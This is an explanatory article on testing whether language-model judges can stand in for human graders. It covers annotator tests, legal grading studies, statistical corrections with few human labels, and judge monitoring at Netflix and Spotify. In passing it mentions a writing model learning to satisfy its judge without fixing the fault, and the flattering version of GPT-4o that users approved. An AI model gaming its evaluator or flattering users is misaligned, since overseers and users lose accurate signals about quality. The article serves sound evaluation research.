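Lawyers who grade exams disagree a great deal, as HealthBench's doctors did. In a German experiment from 2024, 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams on a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. The highest and lowest grades for each exam differed by more than six points on average. No evaluator can agree closely with all of these graders, so an agreement figure alone does not show whether a model judge is good enough. A more useful test is whether the judge agrees with the group as well as one of its members does.

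Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a model may replace a human annotator, meaning a person who labels or grades texts.

### Leaving out one reviewer at a time

The test needs at least three people who have graded a shared sample, ideally of 50 to 100 texts. It then works as follows:

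1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each text, count how many of the remaining annotators gave the same verdict as the model, and how many gave the same verdict as the person set aside. Whoever has more matches did better on that text.
3. Calculate the share of texts on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both shares.
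4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's share, because the model is cheaper. The model wins against this person if its own share is significantly higher than what remains.
5. Repeat this for every annotator. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

For grades on a scale, the test compares distances from the other annotators' grades instead of counting matches.

Suppose a model and three lawyers, Anna, Ben and Clara, each grade the same 100 legal answers as pass or fail. The table shows four of the answers, with Clara set aside.

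| Anna | Ben | Clara | Model | Clara's matches | Model's matches | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | 0 | 2 | Model |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | 2 | 0 | Clara |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 2 | 2 | Tie |

Over all 100 answers, the invented results are:

| Person set aside | Model better | Person better | Tie | Model's share | Person's share |
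|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 16 | 12 | 72 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Ben | 10 | 12 | 78 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Anna | 2 | 12 | 86 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The number 12 appears in every row because, with three people and two possible verdicts, a person can do better than the model only when all three people agree and the model disagrees with them.

The test statistic for each person is

t = (person's share − model's share − ε) / standard error

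With ε at 0.15, t is −3.6 for Clara, −2.8 for Ben and −1.4 for Anna. The results for Clara and Ben are still significant after correcting for three comparisons, so the model wins against both. It trails Anna by 10 points, which is within the allowance, but 100 answers are too few to rule out a true gap of 15 points or more. The model wins against two of the three people, a winning rate of 0.67, so it passes.

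### What a pass means

Calderon and colleagues used an allowance of 0.1 when the annotators were crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs the most. In the example, the model would beat only Clara with an allowance of 0.1, so it would fail. With no allowance, it would beat nobody. A pass therefore means the model is not much worse than a typical reviewer, and the developer decides how much worse is acceptable. Developers can also require the model to beat more than half of the annotators when mistakes would be serious.

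The test treats the annotators' shared opinion as the truth, so its result depends on who the annotators are. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for verdicts such as pass and fail, the best possible judge always gives the majority's verdict. If Anna, Ben and Clara all relied on a precedent that a higher court had since overturned, a model that applied the current law would lose to each of them.

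Raw agreement with human labels can be misleading without a comparison between the model and people. Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten sets of human labels. For one set, crowdworkers named the relationship between two associated words. GPT-4o matched the majority's label only 38% of the time but still passed, because pairs of crowdworkers agreed only 33% of the time. On expert comparisons of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time but did not win against any of the three experts. The MT-Bench sample was smaller, which makes wins harder to establish, but in a further analysis the best model for that dataset failed at every sample size tried.

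A model can also pass one part of a task and fail another. When models examined images of skin lesions, they passed the questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A developer who needs a model to judge several qualities should test it on each one.

The original test requires the same people to grade the whole sample, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of texts, each with at least three human labels, and measures how well the labels agree after correcting for chance. It then replaces one human label per text with the model's and measures agreement again. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.60, disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44, so agreement may fall to 0.56.

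Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning first, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When each model used its best prompt for the dataset, they passed in 95, although choosing the best of several prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. The result depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one task is weak evidence that a model will pass on another. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement among people is at least 0.2, since otherwise there is hardly any shared opinion for a model to reproduce.

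### Grading German law exams

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) used the original test to check a language model as a judge of German legal reasoning. In a German law exam, students read the facts of a case, find the rule that applies, define its elements, show how the facts satisfy each element, and state the result. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, read the task, an expert's reference solution and the answer to be graded. It scored ten qualities worth 100 points in total, and a table converted the score to the usual 18-point scale.

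To check these grades, Nagl and colleagues selected 45 solutions to 15 tasks. Each task had one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person using AI and one by a model. Three reviewers from a group of five graded each solution blind. The person who had set the task also graded the solutions, knowing the intended answer.

GPT-5.4-mini's scores correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' averages, and its kappa on whether a solution should pass was 0.60. Its scores differed from the reviewers' average by 10.8 points out of 100, while the highest and lowest of the three reviewers' scores were typically 23.9 points apart. METEOR, a word-matching metric that gives credit for synonyms, correlated nearly as well with the reviewers' grades, at about 0.72. German exam answers follow a fixed structure and cite the same statutes, so a good answer shares many words with the reference solution.

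The alternative annotator test was more demanding. The table gives the results for six judges on human-written solutions, with an allowance of 0.15.

| Judge | Winning rate against the five blind reviewers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.20 or less |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.20 or less |

Two judges passed, but with only five reviewers, a single win is the difference between a winning rate of 0.40 and one of 0.60. Each reviewer had graded 7 to 21 of the relevant solutions, far fewer than the 50 to 100 that Calderon and colleagues recommend. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate ran from 0.15 to 0.95, so the data are compatible with a judge that could replace hardly any of the reviewers or nearly all of them. Nagl and colleagues call the result a promising direction,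 not an established finding.

They also ran a version of the test that compares how close the judge and each blind reviewer come to the grade given by one expert, the person who set the task. GPT-5.4-mini again had a winning rate of 0.60 on human-written solutions, but 0.00 on model-written ones. All six judges showed the same drop. The judges failed even though this version's allowance of 0.2 makes the test easier to pass than an allowance of 0.15 would. Nagl and colleagues describe 0.2 as the stricter setting.

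A winning rate of zero means that the test could not establish a single win for the judge, but it does not prove that the judge was worse than every reviewer. There were only 15 model-written solutions, and each reviewer had graded only about nine. However, the correlation between the judge's scores and the reviewers' also fell, from 0.76 on human-written solutions to 0.64 on model-written ones, and from 0.76 to 0.62 for the correctness of the legal result. One possible reason is that models write fluently in the expected structure even when they skip a step of the argument, which makes good and bad answers harder to tell apart.

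This matters because the benchmark mainly uses the judge to grade model-written solutions. The judge may do better at ranking systems, which requires only accurate averages. For example, it scored people's AI-assisted solutions 15.7 points higher on average than their unassisted ones, and the blind reviewers found a gap of about 14 points. The six judges also ranked the 12 systems in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.92 to GPT-5.4-mini's ranking. But this agreement is only between models, and the sample of 15 model-written solutions was too small to rank the 12 systems by human grades.

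### Consistent judges can still be wrong

A second legal study shows why agreement between judges is weak evidence. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They asked it to write a legal assessment and predict whether the Court had found a violation. They tested three kinds of instruction: a basic prompt, an expert's step-by-step method, and a method the model had derived from the Court's own guide.

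Three senior law students compared the assessments with the Court's. They checked each assessment for four steps of the argument, such as whether the state had interfered with free expression and whether the interference was proportionate. They also rated how thoroughly the model had treated each step and how concise the whole assessment was. Three model judges, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, did the same. The students evaluated 22 cases.

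| Instructions | Thoroughness, students (out of 5) | Thoroughness, model judges (out of 5) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 3.95 | 3.61 | 82% |
| Expert's method | 4.45 | 4.13 | 77% |
| Method from the Court's guide | 4.22 | 4.00 | 77% |

On average, the model judges gave slightly lower scores than the students but ranked the three kinds of instruction in the same order. Yet Raina and colleagues found that the judges' ratings, though consistent, aligned only weakly with the students'. They concluded that model judges were reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation.

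*Reliable* here means that an evaluator gives similar results each time, or that several evaluators do. *Valid* means that the results measure what they are supposed to. Three examiners who all reward length will agree closely, but their marks will be a poor guide to legal skill. Language models may well share habits like this because they learn from much of the same text by similar methods, and adding more model judges would not remove a shared habit.

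The study is small, and its standard was the opinion of three students, not practising judges. Most of the ratings were also high, and such limited variation tends to lower a correlation. The weak alignment may therefore overstate how badly the model judges would do on a more varied set of answers.

Checking whether the model's predictions were correct would not have been a good replacement for the students or the judges. The basic prompt produced the least thorough assessments but the most correct predictions, by one case. With each of the other two methods, the model was right 77% of the time, which is as often as it would have been by always predicting a violation.

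### Research proposals that divide the experts

Legal graders share training and a marking scheme, but researchers who assess proposals for new work have less in common. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A model that did this well could save researchers time by sorting ideas before anyone worked on them.

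Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 questions, 135 in all. Ten researchers took part, and four of them scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched another researcher's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, preferences that researchers held with strong confidence matched those of colleagues outside the discussion 68% of the time.

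Baig and colleagues built their test from these confident preferences, keeping only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. The figure was 83% for the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten points either way, but Fable 5 still fell clearly short of the researchers.

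The rubric asked researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but models focused on this anyway, which caused some of Fable 5's errors. It chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Models' stated preferences also shifted by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places.

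Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at judging proposals, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with researchers.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance to form a considered view. The commenter estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which matches the schedule in the paper, while the model reasoned only briefly and could not search the web. More time might change the researchers' preferences as well as the model's. The 77% figure also comes from unusually clear cases. On ordinary pairs, researchers agreed about half the time, so a model had almost no common judgement to copy.

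A model may also disagree with researchers and be right. TASTE can't detect this, because it does not include the results of the proposed research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured a related skill by its results. Models designed a series of experiments on a given problem, a separate program ran them, and the score depended on how much progress the models made with limited computing. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each task. Choosing good experiments for a fixed problem is different from choosing the problem, so the two results do not conflict. But where someone can measure the outcome, developers don't need to treat expert opinion as the final standard.

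### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

A judge that fails these tests can still help a developer who only wants to know how good a system is on average. People grade a small random sample, and the developer uses their grades to correct the judge's average over a much larger set. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 texts. People grade another 200 texts drawn at random from the same source and pass 70% of them, while the judge passes 78% of those 200. The judge has been too generous by eight points, so the corrected estimate is

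80% + (70% − 78%) = 72%

The general formula, as given by Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, is

estimate = λ · J_large + (H_small − λ · J_small)

J_large is the judge's average on the texts without human labels. On the labelled sample, H_small is the people's average and J_small is the judge's. The number λ controls how much weight the judge gets. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1 it is the simple correction above.

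The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however biased the judge is. Because the 200 texts are a random sample, the judge's expected average on them is the same as on the other 10,000. The two judge terms therefore cancel on average, leaving the human average.

The benefit is a smaller margin of error. In the example, suppose the judge and the people disagree on 32 of the 200 texts, or 16%. Since their pass rates differ by eight points, the judge passed 24 texts that people failed and failed 8 that people passed. The variance of the human verdicts is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while the variance of the difference between the two verdicts is 0.16 − 0.08² = 0.154. The correction depends on this smaller variance, so the 200 labels give about the same precision as 1.3 times as many labels without a judge, after allowing for the small uncertainty in the judge's average over the 10,000 texts.

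Setting λ to about 0.65, the best value here, improves on this. It gives an estimate of 71.3%, as precise as one from about 1.5 times as many human labels alone. The judge in this example has a kappa of 0.59, almost the same as GPT-5.4-mini's in BenGER, so a judge of roughly that quality would save about a third of the human work.

Another method corrects for the two kinds of mistake separately. In the example, the judge passed 94% of the texts that people passed and 40% of those that people failed. If it makes mistakes at the same rates on the larger set, the share of texts that people would pass is

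(0.80 − 0.40) / (0.94 − 0.40) = 0.74

The difference between 72% and 74% is well within the margin of error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes these two rates in a larger statistical model that can also account for a judge being more accurate on some kinds of text than others.

Both corrections depend on human labels of answers from the system under evaluation. If a developer tunes the system, the judge may score its new answers more leniently, and last month's eight-point correction will then be wrong. A developer who keeps tuning must therefore keep collecting labels, much as Netflix compares its judge with human raters every week. The corrections also apply only to averages. They don't identify which 24 texts in every 200 the judge wrongly passed, so they can't make its individual scores safe to use for best-of-n or training.

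### How much human work a judge can save

Gao, Sicilia and Shi worked out a rule for estimating the share of human labels an automatic evaluator saves when comparing two systems. People and the evaluator each score both systems' outputs on the same texts. For each text, the researcher calculates the difference between the two systems' human scores and the difference between their automatic scores. When there are many more unlabelled texts than labelled ones, the share of human labels saved is approximately the square of the correlation between the human and automatic differences. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the labels, and a correlation of about 0.7 saves half.

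They checked the method on six sets of translations from WMT, and in their resampling experiments the rule closely predicted how many labels were saved. By the same rule, Gemini 3.6 Flash's correlation of 0.736 on individual translations in the WMT26 contest would save roughly half the labels, and CometKiwi's 0.426 would save less than a fifth. These estimates are rough because the contest may not have calculated its correlations separately for each pair of systems.

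The rule squares the correlation, so it does not matter whether the correlation is positive or negative. A metric that reliably gave worse translations higher scores would save as much work as one that just as reliably gave them lower scores. The rule therefore measures how useful an evaluator is within the correction, but it is a poor measure of whether anyone should trust the evaluator alone.

Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023) had found savings of a similar size with a different statistical model, in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*. They combined human and automatic comparisons of dialogue systems, translations and summaries. They needed about half the usual number of human labels to reach statistically significant results, and the outcome matched a fully human evaluation in 95% of cases. Without the correction, the automatic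 metrics too often rated one system significantly better than another.

Developers evaluating the strongest models may not be able to cut the number of human labels they need by much more than half. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce that number by more than half.

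Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge assesses those answers with 90% accuracy. A judge that passed every answer would reach that accuracy but save no human labelling, because its verdicts would not show which answers were wrong. The most useful judge with the same accuracy rejects every wrong answer, and its only mistakes are rejecting some right ones. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones is 0.44, so adding its verdicts makes the human labels as informative as 1.8 times as many labels alone. As both accuracies approach 100%, this best-case multiplier approaches two.

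The limit does not apply when the judge is more accurate than the model. In the 200-text example, people passed only 70% of the system's texts, and the judge agreed with people on 84%, so a better judge could in principle have saved more than half the labels. An old or small model is therefore easier to evaluate with few human labels than a new one that may be better than any available judge. In Dorner, Nastl and Hardt's experiments, the savings were smaller than the limit allowed.

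## Explanations at Netflix: a model judge in daily use

Human labels go out of date when the text they describe changes, so a company that publishes new machine-written text every week has to keep paying people to read some of it. By August 2026, Netflix had built a routine for this while testing short explanations of its recommendations. In a series of app experiments, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of different explanations a week, and model judges selected the ones members would see. Computing for both tasks cost a few thousand dollars a week, or roughly a cent per explanation.

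The explanations compare a title with similar ones, as in this invented example: "Like *The Crown*, this drama follows a powerful family through decades of private quarrels". Such a sentence can be false, or true but misleading. For example, two stand-up specials may share tags in Netflix's catalogue but come from very different cultures.

### Labels with written reasons

Human raters first labelled about 900 explanations as passing or failing on three criteria and wrote down their reasons. Netflix keeps the exact definitions of the most important criteria confidential. Its engineers concluded that a modest set of labels with reasons is more useful than a large set without them.

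Lai and colleagues found that judges used for training can give the right verdict for the wrong reason, and the judge's explanations help to expose this. Suppose a rater fails the example above because the drama covers only one year, but the judge fails it for being too long. That judge will probably pass the next false claim if it is short.

Netflix's method, Reasoning-Aligned Rubric Tuning, looks for such cases:

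1. The judge applies its current rubric to the labelled explanations and writes a verdict and a reason for each.
2. A second model compares the judge's reason with the rater's.
3. Where the verdicts or the reasons differ, a model rewrites the rubric to deal with the mismatch.
4. The judge tries again with the new rubric.

Only the rubric changes, so an editor can read the exact criteria the judge now applies. Netflix compared this method with a version that used verdicts alone, but not with general-purpose tools for improving prompts. The judge and the second model come from the same family, so the second model may accept a bad reason that it would also have produced. Netflix had people check some of the second model's comparisons, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

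When Netflix scores a rubric, catching bad text counts three times as much as the competing goal of not rejecting good text. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect:

| Rubric | Bad explanations caught | Good explanations passed | Equal weights | Three to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| B | 80% | 95% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Netflix would choose B with equal weights but A with its own. Passing a false explanation is much worse than rejecting a good one, because members may choose a film based on the false explanation. When the judge rejects a good one, the system writes another or shows the title without an explanation, as Netflix did before.

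### Three chances to revise

In the experiments, the model wrote an explanation and the judge assessed it. If the explanation failed, the model revised it using the judge's criticism, up to three times. The system dropped any explanation that still failed. More than 75% passed. A strict judge is much more practical for Netflix than for a chat assistant, because Netflix can leave out an explanation without users noticing, while a chat assistant has to reply.

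Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an explanation contains a false claim that the revisions never fix, and the judge has a 10% chance of missing it each time. Over the first review and three more, the chance that it gets through at least once is

1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

This assumes the four reviews are independent. A judge that has caught a claim once will probably catch it again, so the real figure should be lower, unless the model rewords the claim in a way that is harder for the judge to check.

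Netflix's engineers suggest later using the judge as a reward to train the model that writes the explanations. They would treat the essential criteria as fixed requirements, so the model could not offset a serious fault by doing well on something less important. Training would put the judge under much more optimization pressure than three revisions do, as developers who trained health models on rubrics found.

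### The weekly check

Each week, people label a fresh sample of about 300 explanations. The sample gives extra weight to new titles and includes explanations that the judge passed at once, passed after revision or rejected. Netflix can use the rejected ones to find good explanations that the judge wrongly dropped, and the revised ones to see whether the model has learned to satisfy the judge without fixing the fault.

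At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority verdict counts as correct. Netflix then scores the judge and every rater against the majority and requires that

judge's score ≥ raters' mean − 2 × raters' standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far apart the raters' scores are. The table applies the rule to three invented weeks.

| Raters' scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum for the judge |
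|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86, 0.90, 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| 0.76, 0.84, 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

A fixed minimum of 0.82 would raise a false alarm in the second week, when people also found the explanations hard to judge. But Netflix's rule is lenient. In the first week, a judge scoring 0.83 would pass despite doing worse than all three raters. The same can happen in other weeks, because the lowest of three scores can never be more than about 1.15 standard deviations below their mean. The Alternative Annotator Test used for the legal judges also makes an allowance for the model, but the developer chooses the size of that allowance in advance, whereas Netflix's depends on how much a few raters happen to disagree that week.

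The rule slightly favors the raters over the judge, because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority and the judge has no vote. The judge's score also varies by chance. If the score is simple agreement and the judge's true rate is 85%, its result on 300 explanations will typically vary by about two points from week to week, and by more on the new titles, which Netflix also checks separately.

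Netflix adds each week's labels to its benchmark, regardless of the judge's scores. If the judge falls below the minimum on any measure, the company also retunes the rubric and has a person approve the new version before using it. The judge stayed above the minimum in every weekly sample during the main user test, so Netflix has tested the automatic retuning only offline. The experiments lasted months, which is too short to show how changes over several years would affect the judge.

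Even while the scores stayed high, raters doing the weekly reading found explanations that met every essential criterion but were confusing or oddly phrased. They also found borderline cases where the verdict depended on how confidently the explanation made its claim. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's writing experts change the guidelines that both the raters and the judge follow. An agreement score could not have revealed these problems, because a judge and a rater who apply the same incomplete guidelines will agree.

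### What the user test measured

Netflix's engineers regard agreement with raters as necessary but not sufficient. Agreement shows that the explanations meet the company's standard, but they might still not help members. The company therefore ran a five-week A/B test on its mobile app with tens of millions of members. One group saw explanations that the judge had approved, and the other saw none.

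Viewing of titles that members had not watched before rose by 0.2%, and the number of sessions in which a member successfully played something rose by 0.3%. These are relative changes, so if 60% of sessions had ended with a play before, 60.18% would now, or 18 more in every 10,000. Netflix considers changes of this size meaningful for a single feature, and both were statistically significant at the 5% level. But it reported only the measures it thought most relevant to discovery, and a company that looks at many measures will find some significant changes by chance.

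The test is stronger evidence for the explanations than for the judge. The comparison group saw no explanations, so the gains could have come entirely from the model that wrote them. To measure the judge's contribution, Netflix would need a third group that saw unscreened explanations. Netflix would have an obvious reason not to run that test, since members would see text that the judge would have rejected. Netflix received no complaints from members about the quality of the explanations, but few people are likely to report a bad sentence under a film. The test covered only one type of explanation in one version of the app.

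### Synopses and the writers who judge them

Netflix has published more evidence about its judges of synopses, the short descriptions that help members decide what to watch. It has hundreds of thousands of synopses, usually several for each show. Language models draft some of them, and human writers and editors are still involved, according to ZenML's *Automated Synopsis Generation Pipeline with Human-in-the-Loop Quality Control* (2025).

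Netflix (2026) began building its judges by getting its writers to agree on scores. Three expert writers scored each of about 1,000 synopses but often disagreed at first. The company then held eight practice rounds of about 50 synopses each. It replaced a four-point scale with pass or fail, let writers look up past examples and kept a searchable list of common errors. Agreement rose to about 80%.

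The finished judges agree with the writers at least 85% of the time. Writers agree with each other less often, but the two figures are not directly comparable, so the judges may not be more reliable than another writer. A language model used the rubric to combine several writers' scores into final labels for about 600 synopses, and writers reviewed the cases with substantial disagreement. Such labels may be easier for a judge built on a similar model to match than any one writer's opinion.

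Netflix found that one prompt covering every criterion worked badly, so each criterion has its own judge. Longer reasoning improved the verdicts on tone but was tedious for writers to read. The judge now reasons at length and then writes a short summary before its verdict, which raised accuracy on tone from 86.55% to 87.85%. That is about eight more correct verdicts on 600 synopses, a small improvement that could partly be luck. Averaging five verdicts and rounding the result also helped on tone and clarity. It didn't help on precision, where the judge wrote short reasons and its five verdicts were nearly always the same.

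Four judges check a synopsis for factual accuracy, covering the plot, the cast and crew, the awards, and details such as genre and release date. Each receives only the information it needs, and a synopsis fails if any judge fails it. As with the explanations, this puts catching errors ahead of passing good text. If each judge wrongly failed 5% of accurate synopses and their mistakes were independent, together they would fail about 19%. These wrong failures do little harm because a writer can recheck the synopsis, often weeks or months before the show appears.

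Netflix has since redesigned the fact-checker. According to thenote.app, which summarises the company's engineering posts, the new version catches 86% of faulty synopses, up from 77%, and the reasons it gives overlap with people's 82% of the time, up from 69%.

Netflix also checked whether the judges' scores were related to what members did. It measured how often people who saw a synopsis started the show, and how often those who started soon gave up. Because most shows have several synopses, Netflix could compare synopses of the same show, so that the show's popularity did not affect the comparison. Synopses with higher scores tended to attract more viewers and lose fewer of them early, and the precision and clarity scores were especially informative.

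Unlike the test of the explanations, this is evidence about the judge, but it is only a correlation because Netflix acknowledges that it did not randomly vary the scores. A clearer synopsis may also name a famous actor or be shown to members who were more likely to enjoy the show.

### Does a better score predict a better result?

Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* (May 2026) describes how the company routinely addresses that question. Teams use judges to reject weak ideas early, then test the remaining ones on users. Afterwards they run the judge on data from the user test to see whether the version it preferred also did better with users. If it didn't, the judge is rewarding something users don't respond to, and the team can change the judge.

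Only about 12% of Spotify's user tests end with the company shipping an improvement. Teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent damage to something they were not trying to change, such as session length, crash rates or how many people keep using the service. No offline evaluation had flagged these problems. A judge that reads text could hardly have predicted a crash, so even a perfect judge of writing could not fully replace user tests.

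Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, asked what evidence would let Spotify or any other company skip the user test. The company needs records of how much many past changes altered both the judge's score and users' behaviour, to tell whether a gain in the score predicts an improvement in behaviour. Agreement between the judge and human raters is not enough to show this.

Such records make the connection look weaker than it is, because both measurements contain random error. In Schultzberg's example of a customer-support assistant, the true changes in the judge's score explain 60% of the variation in the true effects on users. But only 80% of the variation in the measured scores is real, and only 50% of the variation in the measured effects. The company would therefore see

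0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

or 24% instead of 60%. It can correct for this if it knows how large the errors are.

Even after the correction, the judge in this example could replace few user tests. Suppose the company accepts a 10% risk of shipping a change that does not help users, and the same risk of abandoning one that does. It could ship changes that raised the judge's score by at least 2.94 percentage points and abandon those that lowered it by at least 3.02. This would settle about 20% of changes, and the rest would still need a user test.

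A small bias in the judge can make things much worse. Suppose 63% of the old assistant's replies are good and 65% of the new one's. The judge wrongly passes 5% of bad replies from either version. It correctly passes 90% of the old version's good replies but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because the style is unfamiliar. It will then pass

- old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%
- new version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

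The better assistant gets the lower score, and testing it on more replies would only make the company more certain of the wrong answer.

A company that stops testing the changes its judge approves no longer learns whether those approvals are right. Schultzberg recommends still sending a random share of approved changes to a user test. Netflix does something similar by having raters check a weekly sample, but that can't show whether members have stopped responding to text that raters still like.

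*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports that an assistant's scores in simulated conversations correlated strongly with results from real customers at Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users. For questions about card deliveries, the assistant's new version raised a measure of customers' willingness to recommend the service by 37 percentage points over earlier versions. Differences that large are easier to predict than Netflix's fractions of a percent. A customer asking about a missing card also wants much the same thing as the company, which is to settle the matter quickly.

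### Value to the viewer or to the company

The two interests can differ for headlines. Schultzberg had GPT-4o-mini rate how clearly headlines told readers what they would get, using 183 headline changes that the news site Upworthy had tested on its readers. After correction for random error, changes in clarity explained only 2.3% of the variation in changes in clicks. By the same rule as before, the site could safely skip the user test only if a headline's clarity rating rose by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

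The judge may still have been good at recognising clear headlines. A headline that leaves out the point can win clicks from people who then find the article wasn't worth opening, while a clear one can let them skip it. If the site had tuned its judge to predict clicks, the judge might have become worse at identifying what helped readers.

Netflix's measures have a similar weakness. An explanation that quickly shows a member that a film is not for them is useful, but it doesn't add to the number of successful plays, while one that persuades the member to watch a dull film does. More viewing of unfamiliar titles may mean that people found things they enjoyed, or only that they tried more things, and the figures for the explanations don't show which.

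The synopsis measures are better in this respect, because a misleading description should lead people to give up early. Netflix has also found in user tests that its two measures are reasonable short-term signs of whether members will keep their subscriptions. The company wants retention, which also partly reflects value to members, since they can cancel if they are not getting enough for their money. But people also keep subscriptions out of habit, or for one series, and neither reason shows that the text helped them. Before Netflix described its synopsis judges, a critic complained in TheWrap's *Hey Netflix, What the Heck Happened to Your Blurbs?* that the descriptions had become merely annoying. A reader like that may keep watching, and the data would then not show the annoyance.

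People could judge the explanations instead, but users can approve of text that harms them, as they did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. It may help to ask members after they have watched the film, when they can say whether the explanation was fair.

In a small Spotify study, *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 summarised 47 people's listening over 90 days and predicted which podcast episodes would suit them. The listeners then gave their own opinions of 277 recommendations. GPT-4.1 agreed with them 75% of the time. In 17% of cases it approved an episode that the listener did not consider a good fit, which accounts for about two-thirds of its mistakes.

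The 75% also makes the judge look better than it was. On a measure that accounts for how common good recommendations are, it scored 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When it compared two lists of recommendations, it chose the one the listener preferred 66% of the time, against 51% for a simple measure of text similarity. With 47 listeners, the 66% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Some listeners wanted familiar shows on subjects they already followed, while others wanted variety, so the same list could suit one listener but not another.

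## One judge and two panels of raters: whose judgement is copied

Spotify's listeners wanted different things from the same list of podcasts. Whole groups of raters can differ too, so an evaluator that agrees closely with one group may not agree with another at all. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports an extreme case in which one model judge's scores for 1,600 summaries correlated at about 0.55 with one panel's ratings and at about 0.04 with another's.

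### Two panels, the same summaries

The ratings come from a collection that Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) built at Yale and Salesforce and described in *SummEval*. Sixteen systems each summarised the same 100 news articles. Raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the facts in the article, fluency, and relevance (how well it selected the important content). Liu and colleagues later tested G-Eval on these summaries.

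The expert panel consisted of three people who had written papers on summarisation. For the other panel, five crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each summary. They worked in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia, had at least 10,000 approved tasks and earned about $12 an hour. Fabbri and colleagues found a correlation close to zero between the two panels' average scores.

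Three summaries of a story about a Queen's guard who slipped on a manhole cover show the difference:

| Summary | Consistency, experts | Consistency, crowd | Fluency, experts | Fluency, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and accurate | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Contains "caught on a manhole cover" | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Contains "caught on camera camera camera" | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The experts took points off for the particular fault in each summary, while the crowdworkers' scores hardly changed. The crowdworkers' ratings were too consistent to be guesses.

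### What each panel was tracking

Narayanan used six versions of the Qwen2.5 language model, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, as judges and weighted the digits by their probabilities, as G-Eval does. The table gives correlations for the largest judge and, for comparison, the human raters.

| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
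|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
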